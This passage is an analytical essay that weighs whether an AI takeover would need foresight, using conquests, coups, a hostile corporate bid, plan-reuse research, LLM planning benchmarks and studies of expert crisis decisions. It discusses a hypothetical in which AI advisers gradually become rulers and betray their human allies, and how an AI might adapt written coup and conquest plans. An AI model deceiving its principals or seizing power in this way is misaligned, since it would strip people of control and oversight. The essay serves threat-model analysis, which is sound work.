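Historians doubt parts of the familiar story, including Moctezuma's surrender. Kirkus Reviews reports that the historian Matthew Restall treats the surrender as a legend, and that most of the story comes from a single letter. Cortés wrote the letter himself, to a king whose pardon he needed, so it is weak evidence of how well he predicted Moctezuma's behaviour.

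Accounts of Atahualpa's capture also differ on how much the Spaniards planned. Daniel Rey says in *The Spectator* that the Spanish abandoned diplomacy in anger after a book, possibly a Bible, fell to the floor during a friar's meeting with the emperor. But Pizarro had already hidden his men in the buildings around the square, so he must at least have prepared for an ambush. Kokotajlo presumes Pizarro was copying Cortés. He may have been, but he had also spent about twenty years around Panama, where Spaniards often captured chiefs. Atahualpa had no such examples to learn from, since news of Moctezuma's fate had not reached Peru.

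### Disease, allies and failed expeditions

Many readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war for the throne. In Mexico, after the Spaniards had fled the capital, smallpox struck it and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac.

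Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had already got far by then, and that smallpox also killed his indigenous allies, who made up most of his army. He suspects that disease helped mainly by creating chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. His main reply is that Afonso succeeded without help from an epidemic, against opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Afonso's case is good evidence that disease cannot explain every such victory. But he took ports rather than empires, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro and ships that few local fleets could match. He also failed more often than the essay suggests. In 1510 he took part in a disastrous attack on Calicut, then captured Goa, lost it within months and recaptured it. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, which guarded the route to the Red Sea. A commander with a fleet can survive such defeats because he can sail away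 and try elsewhere, but the skeptic has in mind a plan that allows no second attempt.

Indigenous allies are a bigger problem for the idea that 500 men conquered Mexico. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors for the final assault. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between indigenous peoples, each pursuing its own aims. Many of Cortés's allies knew far more about the Aztecs than he did, so they could predict things he could not, and he needed only to follow their advice.

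Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson for AI. He suggests imagining a war between people who have AI advisers and people who do not, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers. The advisers would not have to foresee everything themselves, because their human allies would do some of the simulating. But the advisers would have to predict those allies' behaviour well enough to betray them, as the Spanish later betrayed their own allies.

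Another objection is that people remember the successes. Kokotajlo denies having picked convenient examples and says that the conquistadors did not have many failures. But several expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that tried to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of the party are known to have survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa, led about 600 men into what is now the southeastern United States in 1539 and regularly took chiefs hostage there. One of them, Tascalusa, led him to a fortified town full of hidden warriors, who killed some of his men and destroyed most of his supplies. De Soto died in 1542 without finding an empire to conquer.

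De Soto failed in the way the skeptic's second premise predicts. He knew from experience how to take a ruler hostage. The method had worked in an empire where millions of people obeyed one man, but it worked much less well in a region of many small chiefdoms, because the next town had no duty to obey the prisoner.

### How coups work

Coups are better evidence than conquests in one respect, because researchers have counted the failures. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove its leader, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded.

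That count leaves out plots that never came into the open. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Including the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54 percent to 41 percent.

Even 41 percent is high for something so dangerous, but plotters choose when to strike. The economist Francesco Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they move as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging. In a simple version of this idea, success brings a gain G and failure a loss L. Plotters should act once their chance of success reaches

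p = L / (G + L)

If the gain from success (G) equals the loss from failure (L), plotters act when their chance of success reaches 50 percent. If the loss is three times the gain, they wait for 75 percent. Capozza concludes that the observed success rate reflects how plotters balance risk and reward, not the strength of governments. We therefore cannot use that rate to predict how a plan would do if its makers were bad at judging when to act.

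Researchers disagree about what decides the outcome once a coup has begun. According to the historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Edward Luttwak's classic handbook treats a coup like a battle, which the side with better secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactics is likely to win. Naunihal Singh instead compares it to a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side he expects the others to join. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

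The formula above also helps explain Singh's account. An officer who would lose three times as much from joining a failed coup as he would gain from joining a successful one should join only if he thinks its chance of success is above 75 percent. Suppose he puts it at 60 percent, then hears a false radio announcement that the army has already changed sides and raises his estimate to 80 percent. He joins, and if enough others do the same, the announcement becomes true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook's review of the book. The review also notes that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often.

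The two accounts differ less than Orbach suggests. In the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, Luttwak himself describes guns as an aid to persuasion and says that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much. Both men describe a method that plotters could learn from earlier coups, which is to win over key officers, move fast, and make resistance look hopeless.

Several coups have failed although the plotters seemed to have what the method requires. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. According to Orbach, Yeltsin's camp spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters then doubted that their troops would obey and called off an attack on parliament. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers seized television stations, as plotters had done in coups for decades. But President Erdoğan reached the public through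 an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Seizing broadcasters had stopped working because it no longer gave plotters control over what people heard.

In Japan in 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some senior officers seemed ready to support them. The emperor, who usually stayed out of government, decided the outcome by ordering the army to put the rising down. Orbach uses this case to argue that Singh underrates ideology, since the order came from a ruler whom people considered divine.

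### Ghana in 1979

A successful coup in Ghana can be broken down in the same way. Senior officers had already carried out three coups there when Jerry Rawlings, a junior air force officer, led a mutiny in May 1979.

| Step | Precedent | What somebody had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rawlings and a few others mutiny | Junior officers had tried to seize power in 1967 | Whether other soldiers would join (they did not, and he was arrested) |
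| He defends the mutiny at his trial | Many earlier defendants had used trials as a platform | Which grievances would move the soldiers who heard about it |
| Soldiers free him on 4 June | Earlier mutinies | Whether the rest of the army would now follow |
| He announces the revolt on national radio | Standard in Ghana's earlier coups | What undecided units would believe |
| His supporters overcome the loyal troops | Earlier fighting between army factions | How long loyal commanders would hold out |

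Every step had some precedent, but the coup did not follow a plan from beginning to end. The mutiny failed. Mail & Guardian's *The coup that changed Ghana forever* (2021) credits Rawlings's bold statements at the trial with stirring the soldiers, who then released him at midnight. He probably did not plan his arrest to give himself a chance to speak. The soldiers who freed him could see how their comrades had reacted to the trial, so they did not have to predict that reaction weeks in advance.

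The 1967 attempt suggests that what soldiers believe about one another doesn't explain everything. Singh argues that its leaders nearly won because they controlled the messages that others heard, but The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that the attempt collapsed when loyal mid-level officers simply arrested the leaders. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies are also from Ghana, so conclusions drawn from them may not hold elsewhere.

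A successful coup is also a much smaller feat than the takeover the skeptic has in mind. Its leaders already belong to the state, and they inherit an army, a treasury and officials who are used to obeying orders. They count as successful if they hold power for a week. Rawlings handed power to an elected government in September 1979, then overthrew it at the end of 1981.

### Inco buys a battery maker

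A hostile takeover is the purchase of a company against the wishes of its managers. In July 1974 the International Nickel Company of Canada, or Inco, bid for ESB, a large battery maker in Philadelphia, whose managers objected. Smaller companies and individual raiders had made hostile bids for years, but leading companies and their bankers had mostly considered such bids disreputable.

| Step | Precedent | What Inco or its bank had to judge |
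|---|---|---|
| Inco chooses ESB and offers $28 a share, well above the market price | Ordinary practice in friendly purchases | How much ESB would be worth to Inco |
| It makes the offer directly to shareholders | Earlier hostile bids, under rules that Congress had set in 1968 | Whether shareholders would ignore their managers |
| Morgan Stanley, a leading investment bank, helps it | Few or none at a bank of that standing | Whether the bank's other clients would object |
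| Inco outbids United Aircraft, which ESB has brought in as a rival buyer | Any auction | How high the rival would go |
| It runs the battery business | Inco had mined and refined metals | How the battery market would develop |

Inco won at $41 a share. The lawyers and bankers could rely on established practice for most of the work, and misjudging how high the rival would bid would have cost Inco money but not ruined it. Morgan Stanley's part was new for a bank of its standing, and other leading banks and companies soon followed. Companies then developed new defences, such as the poison pill, which makes a hostile purchase far more expensive.

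Inco made its worst error after it had taken over the battery company. It knew little about batteries, lost money on the business, and sold it in the early 1980s. There were plenty of precedents for gaining control, but Inco's experience with nickel did not prepare it to run a battery business well. Inco also gained control more easily than a political plotter would, because the law obliges the losing managers to hand over the company once the bidder owns enough shares.

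### Familiar steps and particular opponents

In all four cases, most of the steps had precedents. The leaders usually had to work out for themselves which step to take, when to take it, and how a particular opponent would respond. The precedents weaken the skeptic's first premise if that premise is about single steps. They do less to weaken the third premise, that success far from precedent requires simulation, because predicting an opponent's response is a form of simulation.

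The number of precedents for a step also depends on how loosely one describes it. Capturing a ruler had many precedents in 1519, but none involved holding the ruler of several million people in his own capital with a few hundred men and no way to retreat. A planner can get ideas from the broad description, but success may depend on the details it omits. Alvarado and de Soto both failed with methods that had worked for Spaniards before.

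A precedent for a step also does not show how the person taking it was thinking. Cortés, Rawlings and Inco's directors could imagine what would happen next, and they may have done so even where habit would have been enough. Their success therefore cannot show that a system without foresight would have done as well. It also does not show that they worked out every response in advance. Cortés's years in the Caribbean could have helped him recognise that the empire was divided, without his working through how each city would behave.

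A language model has read about far more coups and conquests than Cortés could have, which would be a large advantage if a takeover depended mainly on knowing the usual steps. But written accounts contain less about why some rulers' followers stood aside and others attacked, and participants often wrote them to justify themselves, as Cortés did. A system planning from these accounts would still have to judge whether its own opponents were more likely to stand aside, as Atahualpa's army did, or attack, as Tascalusa's did.

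## Borrowing plans that people have written down

Some texts record predictions, which a reader can use without repeating the work behind them. From the early 1900s to the late 1930s, for example, officers in the United States Navy kept revising a plan, code-named Orange, for war with Japan. They expected Japan to strike first and take the Philippines. The American fleet would then fight its way back across the Pacific, capturing islands as bases, until it could blockade Japan. Students at the Naval War College played the war as a game many times.

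Much of the real war followed that outline. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said later that only the kamikaze attacks had been a surprise. This was an overstatement, since Pearl Harbor had also surprised the Navy badly. But an officer who had read the plan knew the fleet would need bases on the way, without having to work out for himself how soon it would run short of fuel.

On this view, a strategy text records consequences that its author has already worked out, so a system trained on the text need not work them out again. This could undermine the skeptic's first premise, because a written takeover plan could serve as a precedent even if nobody had carried it out. It also limits the third premise, because the author may already have done the simulating, just as whoever planned the diversion had done it for the driver at the flooded road.

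### What strategy texts contain

The foresight in these texts varies in quality, mainly because some authors could check their predictions and others could not.

| Kind of text | Foresight it contains | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of strategy | General warnings, such as not to advance faster than supplies can follow | Authors draw them from many cases, but they are vague about any particular one |
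| Case histories | What followed from particular decisions | The events happened, but once and in one set of conditions |
| Contingency plans | What planners expect, with a response to each possibility | Usually not at all |
| Wargame reports | How people playing the other side responded | Against human players, under rules that the organisers wrote |
| Fiction about AI takeover | A chain of events that an author found plausible | Not at all, and the author decides who wins |

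Many texts combine several kinds. Luttwak's handbook on coups, for example, contains both principles and cases. Fiction is the only kind that is directly about AI takeover, and it often skips the hard part. In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles before the computer starts making demands, so the plot is of little use to a machine that doesn't already control such weapons.

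### A timetable for Christmas dinner

Case-based planning is a branch of AI research in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a stored plan, matching it to the new situation and repairing what does not fit. Somebody or something then executes the repaired plan.

Suppose a woman is cooking Christmas dinner for the first time and finds her mother's handwritten timetable. She compares it with her own dinner. Her turkey is the same size and she also has one oven, but she cannot buy goose fat for the potatoes, and one guest is a vegetarian who will need a nut roast.

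The goose fat is easy to replace, because any cookbook lists oil as a substitute. The nut roast needs 45 minutes in the oven, but the timetable keeps the oven full all morning. If she squeezes it in beside the potatoes, they will brown more slowly. If she bakes it at eight, it will be cold by dinner. If she takes the turkey out early and covers it with foil, there will be room, provided the meat stays hot for an hour. Her mother never had to fit in a nut roast, so the daughter has to predict the result of each change herself, and she may still find at two o'clock that the potatoes are pale. The repair stage can therefore need simulation even when the borrowed plan is excellent.

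If her mother had noted in the margin that the turkey comes out at one only because the potatoes need the space, the daughter would know that she could move that step. Storing more than the bare plan sometimes makes it easier to find a new one, a point that *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* makes formally. Strategy texts often give reasons as well as steps, so they may be easier to adapt than a list of instructions.

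Stored plans can also help when none of them fits the goal. *MEMORA* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents built from people's first-person videos. With three of the four language models tested, the memory improved plans more when no single stored episode matched the goal than when one did. Without a match, the model had to do more of the adapting itself.

Current models are only moderately good at repairing technical instructions, even on paper. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests how well models reason about and modify written laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2 percent of the marks and the other models earned between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. When Opus 5 wrote ten answers to each question and only the best counted, it still missed about a quarter of the marks.

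### Why adapting is not always easier

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, showed that in the worst case, adapting an old plan is no easier for a computer than making a new one. Suppose a program could always adapt a plan quickly when one goal changed. To solve a problem with 20 goals, it could start with an empty plan and no goals, add one goal, adapt the plan, and repeat. After 20 quick adaptations it would have a complete plan. So if making the plan from scratch is hard, at least one of those small adaptations must be hard too.

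Adapting a plan can even be harder than starting again if the program has to keep as much of the old plan as possible. Nebel and Koehler found a class of problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch, but for which this kind of repair is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. This is true even when the old and new problems differ by a single goal. A cook who insists on keeping most of her mother's timetable has a similar difficulty, because she has to preserve the old steps as well as make dinner.

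Matching can also take a lot of computation. The program has to match each object in the old plan to one in the new problem, and eight identical blocks can be matched to eight others in 40,320 ways. In Nebel and Koehler's experiments with blocks, one program sometimes took more than five times as long to modify a plan as to make a new one. Another program matched much faster on tasks involving e-mail, because a message can't take the place of a mailbox. A plan involving people, money and computers would have the same advantage.

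These worst cases may be unusual. *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* roughly compares the work of planning from scratch with the work of adapting an old plan. If each of 20 steps offers 3 choices, a planner starting from scratch has about 3.5 billion sequences to consider (3^20). Replacing two wrong steps in an old plan takes about four changes, since the planner has to remove each step and add another. At 3 choices per change, that is 81 possibilities (3^4). By the paper's conservative estimate, adapting is worthwhile if no more than 40 percent of the old steps are wrong. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) reports good results on problems with up to 140 blocks, using a library of thousands of plans. Nebel and Koehler also expected adapting to save work where similar problems have similar plans, as when a factory makes a new version of an existing product.

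Nebel and Koehler's theorems are about computing time, but their definition of a plan is relevant to the skeptic's third premise, which is about prediction. Under that definition, a plan solves a problem only if its steps, applied in order from the starting state, lead to the goal. A planner therefore needs a world model to check an unfamiliar repair in advance. A familiar repair, such as replacing goose fat with oil, doesn't need this check.

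### Planning problems in disguise

A language model that produces a good plan may have worked it out or adapted something it read. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that language models are good at "approximate retrieval", which means reconstructing likely text word by word instead of looking up an exact copy. One way to test whether a model worked out a plan or adapted it is to make retrieval harder without changing the problem.

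Researchers often test planning with Blocksworld, a family of puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) includes a disguised version in which picking up a block is called "attack" and the conditions for doing so are called "province", "planet" and "harmony". The rules are the same, so a conventional planning program does just as well, but a model that relies on remembered text about blocks loses the familiar words it depends on.

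*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3, an early model, solved none of 600 disguised problems and that a version trained to follow instructions solved seven. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 percent of the normal problems, but no ordinary model solved even 5 percent of the disguised ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8 percent of the normal problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3 percent when random strings replaced the misleading words.

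Those results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 newly generated problems of eight types, including logistics and lift control as well as blocks. The models could not use any tools, and a program checked every plan.

| System | Solved with familiar words | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
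| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a leading conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

One valid plan from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps. If steps failed independently, a plan that long would have only an 18 percent chance of succeeding, even if each step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. But the plan was for moving passengers by lift, which involves repeating a simple routine.

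Researchers still disagree about what the remaining drop means. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as confirmation that progress comes from knowledge of the world, not from search. Some evidence for this comes from *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), in which Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the words replaced. Its success rate fell from 67.5 to 40.0 percent. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 60 percent of one set of disguised problems, and 98 percent after being asked to translate the words back into meaningful ones. This is a small example of case-based planning, since the model did better once it had matched the strange problem to a familiar one.

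But retrieval is a poor explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight problem types despite the disguise, and never recognised the other four. If it depended on remembering a type, its score should have fallen much further on the types it didn't recognise. Instead, the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 on the recognised types and from 141 to 134 on the others. Its written reasoning was also much longer when the words were meaningless, as you would expect if it was working the problems out.

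The newest models have not been given this test, but they do well on a related one. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed all 960 of their runs without an illegal move.

Leading models can therefore plan without a familiar text to copy, which weakens the skeptic's fourth premise, that current systems cannot simulate well enough. They also don't have to rely on a borrowed plan for all their foresight. But the prompts in these tests include every rule, and the rules never change, whereas someone adapting an old plan for the real world has to find out which rules still hold.

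A model that borrows a plan also has to notice when no repair will work. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems. It identified only 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54 others. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) found that four models recognised impossible tasks less than 10 percent of the time. At least one of the four, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and old by then, so leading models may do better. A model with this weakness could keep repairing a borrowed plan that it should abandon.

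### From instructions to results

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also compared writing a plan with carrying one out. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it only had to write the plan, but no model solved more than 40 percent when it had to act one step at a time. Acting should have been no harder, because an agent could have read the task, written the whole plan and then followed it. The agents usually acted without checking the current state, and most failures came when an agent attempted something impossible.

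Plans for a human crisis are harder to grade. *MA-Bench* (2026) scores models' operational plans against lists of what they should contain. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, but still averaged 3.1 per plan, 1.4 of them critical. If a plan cannot survive an early mistake, its critical errors probably matter more than the items it omits.

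The best evidence on whether people can turn instructions into results comes from a biology laboratory experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, and could try each task as often as they liked. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

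Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. Chance could easily produce this difference. Both groups could look up written procedures and watch videos, yet 144 of the 153 people did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

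The models may still have helped a little. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the results were in, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success slightly less likely or more than doubled its likelihood. The trial was too small to narrow this range because they had expected far more people to finish.

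Some of the difficulty came from the models' instructions, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. A novice could not easily spot these errors. The participants used models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Current models are much stronger, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is also a poor guide to attacks on software, where a model can carry out its own instructions and no one needs laboratory skills.

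### Known, dated and untried plans

Defenders can read published plans too. This matters most when a plan relies on surprise and a defender can block it easily, for instance by changing a rule about who may approve a payment. Weaknesses that are hard to fix can persist after everyone knows about them. In 2019 the American government ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic. It exposed shortages of equipment and confusion over who was in charge, and the same problems appeared when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. Publication therefore makes a plan less likely to work, but does not make it useless.

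People also write plans for the conditions of their own time. Navy planners built Plan Orange around battleships, and by 1942 the Navy had to rely on aircraft carriers. The outline survived, but officers had to rethink how the fleet would fight. Written plans could fit a takeover by an AI system much less well, because most of the relevant texts describe what armies, parties or companies did with human members. An AI system could copy itself but might have no legal standing or physical presence, so it would have to repair almost every step that depends on who is acting. By the 40 percent estimate, it might do better to start again.

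The most serious objection is that many written plans have never been tried. Germany planned to invade Britain in 1940 but never attempted it. In 1974, former officers from both sides played out the invasion at Sandhurst, the British military academy, and the umpires decided that the Royal Navy would have cut off the German troops who landed. The written plan did not show whether the landing would work, so people had to simulate it to find out.

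Case histories at least show which methods failed. A system that had read a hundred untried plans for a takeover would have no such record, and many of the plans would contradict one another. It could choose the plan that experts praised most, but the experts would not have seen any results either. To choose well, it would have to predict how each plan would turn out.

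## How experts act in crises they have never met

A rescue driver with thirty years' experience may see at a glance that floodwater is too deep, without working out what it would do to the engine. If experts can also do this in emergencies unlike any they have met, then succeeding in a situation far from precedent does not require simulation, and the skeptic's third premise is false. The best-known theory of such judgements is the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision making. Klein holds that experienced people under pressure rarely choose between options, because recognising the kind of situation they are in brings a workable action to mind.

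### Interviews with fire commanders

The theory came out of a 1985 study for the US Army. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) reported interviews with 26 American fire officers about 32 incidents, most of them difficult or unusual. The officers had 23 years' experience on average. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and asked what the officer had seen, known and considered at each point.

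They counted a decision point wherever an officer could have done something else, and found 156. The officers rarely felt they had decided anything, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternative, for example by asking what a foolish novice might have done.

In 127 of the 156 cases (81 percent), the officer recognised the situation as typical and responded in the usual way. The officer had to invent an option in 11 cases and deliberated between options in 18. About 88 percent of the decisions therefore involved no comparison, and 78 percent took less than a minute. Klein and his colleagues had expected officers to compare only two options at a time, an idea they thought radical, but in most cases officers compared none.

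These figures depend on the officers' memories, and the researchers checked one another's coding only informally. Klein and colleagues offered the theory as a hypothesis drawn from the interviews. They studied how officers decided but did not assess whether the decisions were right.

### Recognition, diagnosis and imagined rescues

Klein later described three variants of the model. The simplest is a familiar response to a familiar situation. One officer walking round a burning factory saw flames coming through a wall and immediately ordered his crew to turn their hoses on it. Recognition also brings expectations, which a pure habit lacks. Another officer sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of a house fire, but it had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered his men out, and within a minute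 the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the signs did not fit together as they do in an ordinary house fire.

When a situation is unclear, the commander diagnoses it before acting. At an apartment building, an officer found a fire climbing a laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor to stop it. Then he saw smoke under the roof at the front. He pictured how the fire must have reached the fourth floor, hit the ceiling and spread along the corridor. He called for more crews and prioritized getting people out. He was using a world model, but to explain what had already happened.

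Sometimes the commander understands the situation but doubts that the usual action will work. He then imagines carrying the action out, and changes or rejects it if he sees a problem. In one case, a driver lay unconscious in a crashed car whose doors would not open. The standard method was to cut the car apart with a hydraulic tool. The commander noticed that the roof supports had snapped, so he imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle of the lift and how to support the driver's back. He imagined the rescue at least twice before ordering his crew to do it, and it worked.

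Imagining an action does not guarantee a good result. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, from the supports of a road sign. The rescue commander rejected two standard harnesses because he imagined them endangering her or his crew, and he failed to think of a simple way to adapt one. He then chose a ladder belt, which firefighters wear over thick coats. The woman was slender and slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

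Klein's model therefore supports both sides of the argument over the third premise. A critic can cite the 127 decisions in which officers reported no conscious evaluation of any option. A skeptic can answer that imagining a rescue before attempting it is counterfactual simulation, and that commanders used it when the standard method did not fit. The 88 percent figure is the share of decisions made without comparing options. Those decisions may still have involved simulation, because a commander can simulate one action without comparing it with another.

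### A fire outside everyone's experience

Most of the incidents were difficult examples of familiar kinds of emergency. The exception was a fire at an oil pumping station, where a huge tank ruptured in midwinter and produced a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The fire companies, which came from six small towns, had no water at the site, little foam and no experience of anything similar.

| How the officers decided | Pumping station (22 decisions) | Other incidents (134 decisions) |
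|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and acted | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Deliberated between options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Invented an option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

Recognition became much less common, as the skeptic's second premise would predict, and deliberation did not make up for it. The chiefs spent two days trying to work out what to do, then stopped for a day just to plan. The fire burned for a week. The chiefs needed other people's experience more than better simulation, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and could see immediately what to do.

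The table may partly reflect how much time people had. Officers at the other fires usually had to act within a minute or two, while the chiefs at the pumping station could argue for hours. Someone preparing a takeover might have months to think. The fire study is therefore better evidence of what experts do when they have no time to simulate than of whether a planner with months to prepare could do without simulation.

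### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board. The failure disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the DC-10's steering surfaces. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had thought the loss of all three too unlikely to need a procedure. In the closest exercise the pilots had done, they lost two systems and flew with the third.

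The crew could steer only by changing the thrust of the two engines on the wings. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger came to the cockpit and took over the throttles. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed. Just before touchdown the right wing dropped, and the aircraft broke up on the runway. The crash killed 112 people, one of whom died a month later, and 184 survived.

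The crew recognised much of what they faced. They could tell from the instruments which engine had failed, and they turned to the checklist for shutting it down. They dumped fuel, lowered the wheels by the backup method and prepared to land without flaps, the wing panels that let an aircraft fly slowly. They had trained to do all of this in lesser emergencies. The instructor knew from other landings without flaps that he would have to control the descent with engine power.

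They learned other things by trying them. They started an emergency pump, which did not restore the hydraulics. When the aircraft began a descending turn to the right, the captain reduced the left engine's thrust and the wings started to level. He probably expected something like this, because uneven thrust turns an aircraft, but he could not have known how well it would work on a damaged one. The instructor found that the aircraft kept pulling to the right and that moving the throttles together would not hold it steady, so he worked one with each hand.

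The crew also had to predict the aircraft's movement. The nose rose and fell in a cycle of about a minute, and a change of thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to produce the desired movement, so the instructor had to adjust the thrust based on where the aircraft was going to be. Predictions further ahead were less reliable. About 15 minutes after the failure, the captain told the others they would not make the runway, but they reached it.

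Eighteen seconds before the crash, the captain called for the instructor to close the throttles, as pilots normally do when landing. The instructor refused, saying they would lose control because the thrust was turning the aircraft. He used a causal rule he had been learning for half an hour to predict the effect of a routine action. Nobody knows whether closing the throttles would have been worse.

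Steering with the engines had been tried at least once before, in August 1985, by the crew of a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 that had lost all its hydraulics. That aircraft crashed and more than 500 people died. By some accounts, the instructor who worked the throttles on Flight 232 had since looked into how a DC-10 might fly after such a failure. If so, the situation was less new to him than to the rest of the crew.

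After the accident, the NTSB asked qualified DC-10 pilots to attempt the landing in a simulator that reproduced the damaged aircraft. They could control the speed, the direction or the point of touchdown separately, but it was virtually impossible to control everything at once. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed the aircraft safely on a runway, that training would not have helped, and that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations.

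Flight 232 is evidence against the idea that an expert in a new crisis must simulate the whole course of events in advance. The crew reached the airport through familiar procedures, repeated trial and predictions that mostly covered less than a minute. But in the air they could correct a bad turn with another, while they had only one attempt at landing, which is more like the plans the skeptic has in mind.

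### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist famous for his research on errors of judgement, had reason to doubt Klein's admiring view of experts. As a young man in the Israeli army, he remained sure that he could tell which candidates would make good officers even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. He and Klein spent several years examining their differences and found that they mostly agreed.

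Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, gave two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that signs a person can observe now are reliably connected with what happens later. The person also needs prolonged practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because they have seen many sick babies and soon learned which ones were infected. A trader can rely less on intuition to guess which share will rise, because any reliable public sign would already have changed the price.

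Confidence cannot replace either condition, because a mistaken intuition can feel just like a skilled one. Practice can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed correctly which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them.

### Practice for a takeover

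A takeover would probably meet neither condition. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category as share tips. They cite Philip Tetlock's research, in which highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. However, they consider warfare, like poker, uncertain but regular enough for people to become skilled at it. A takeover would involve both kinds of problem. A hacker finds out within seconds whether a stolen password works, but a plotter may wait a year to learn whether the army will stay loyal to a new government.

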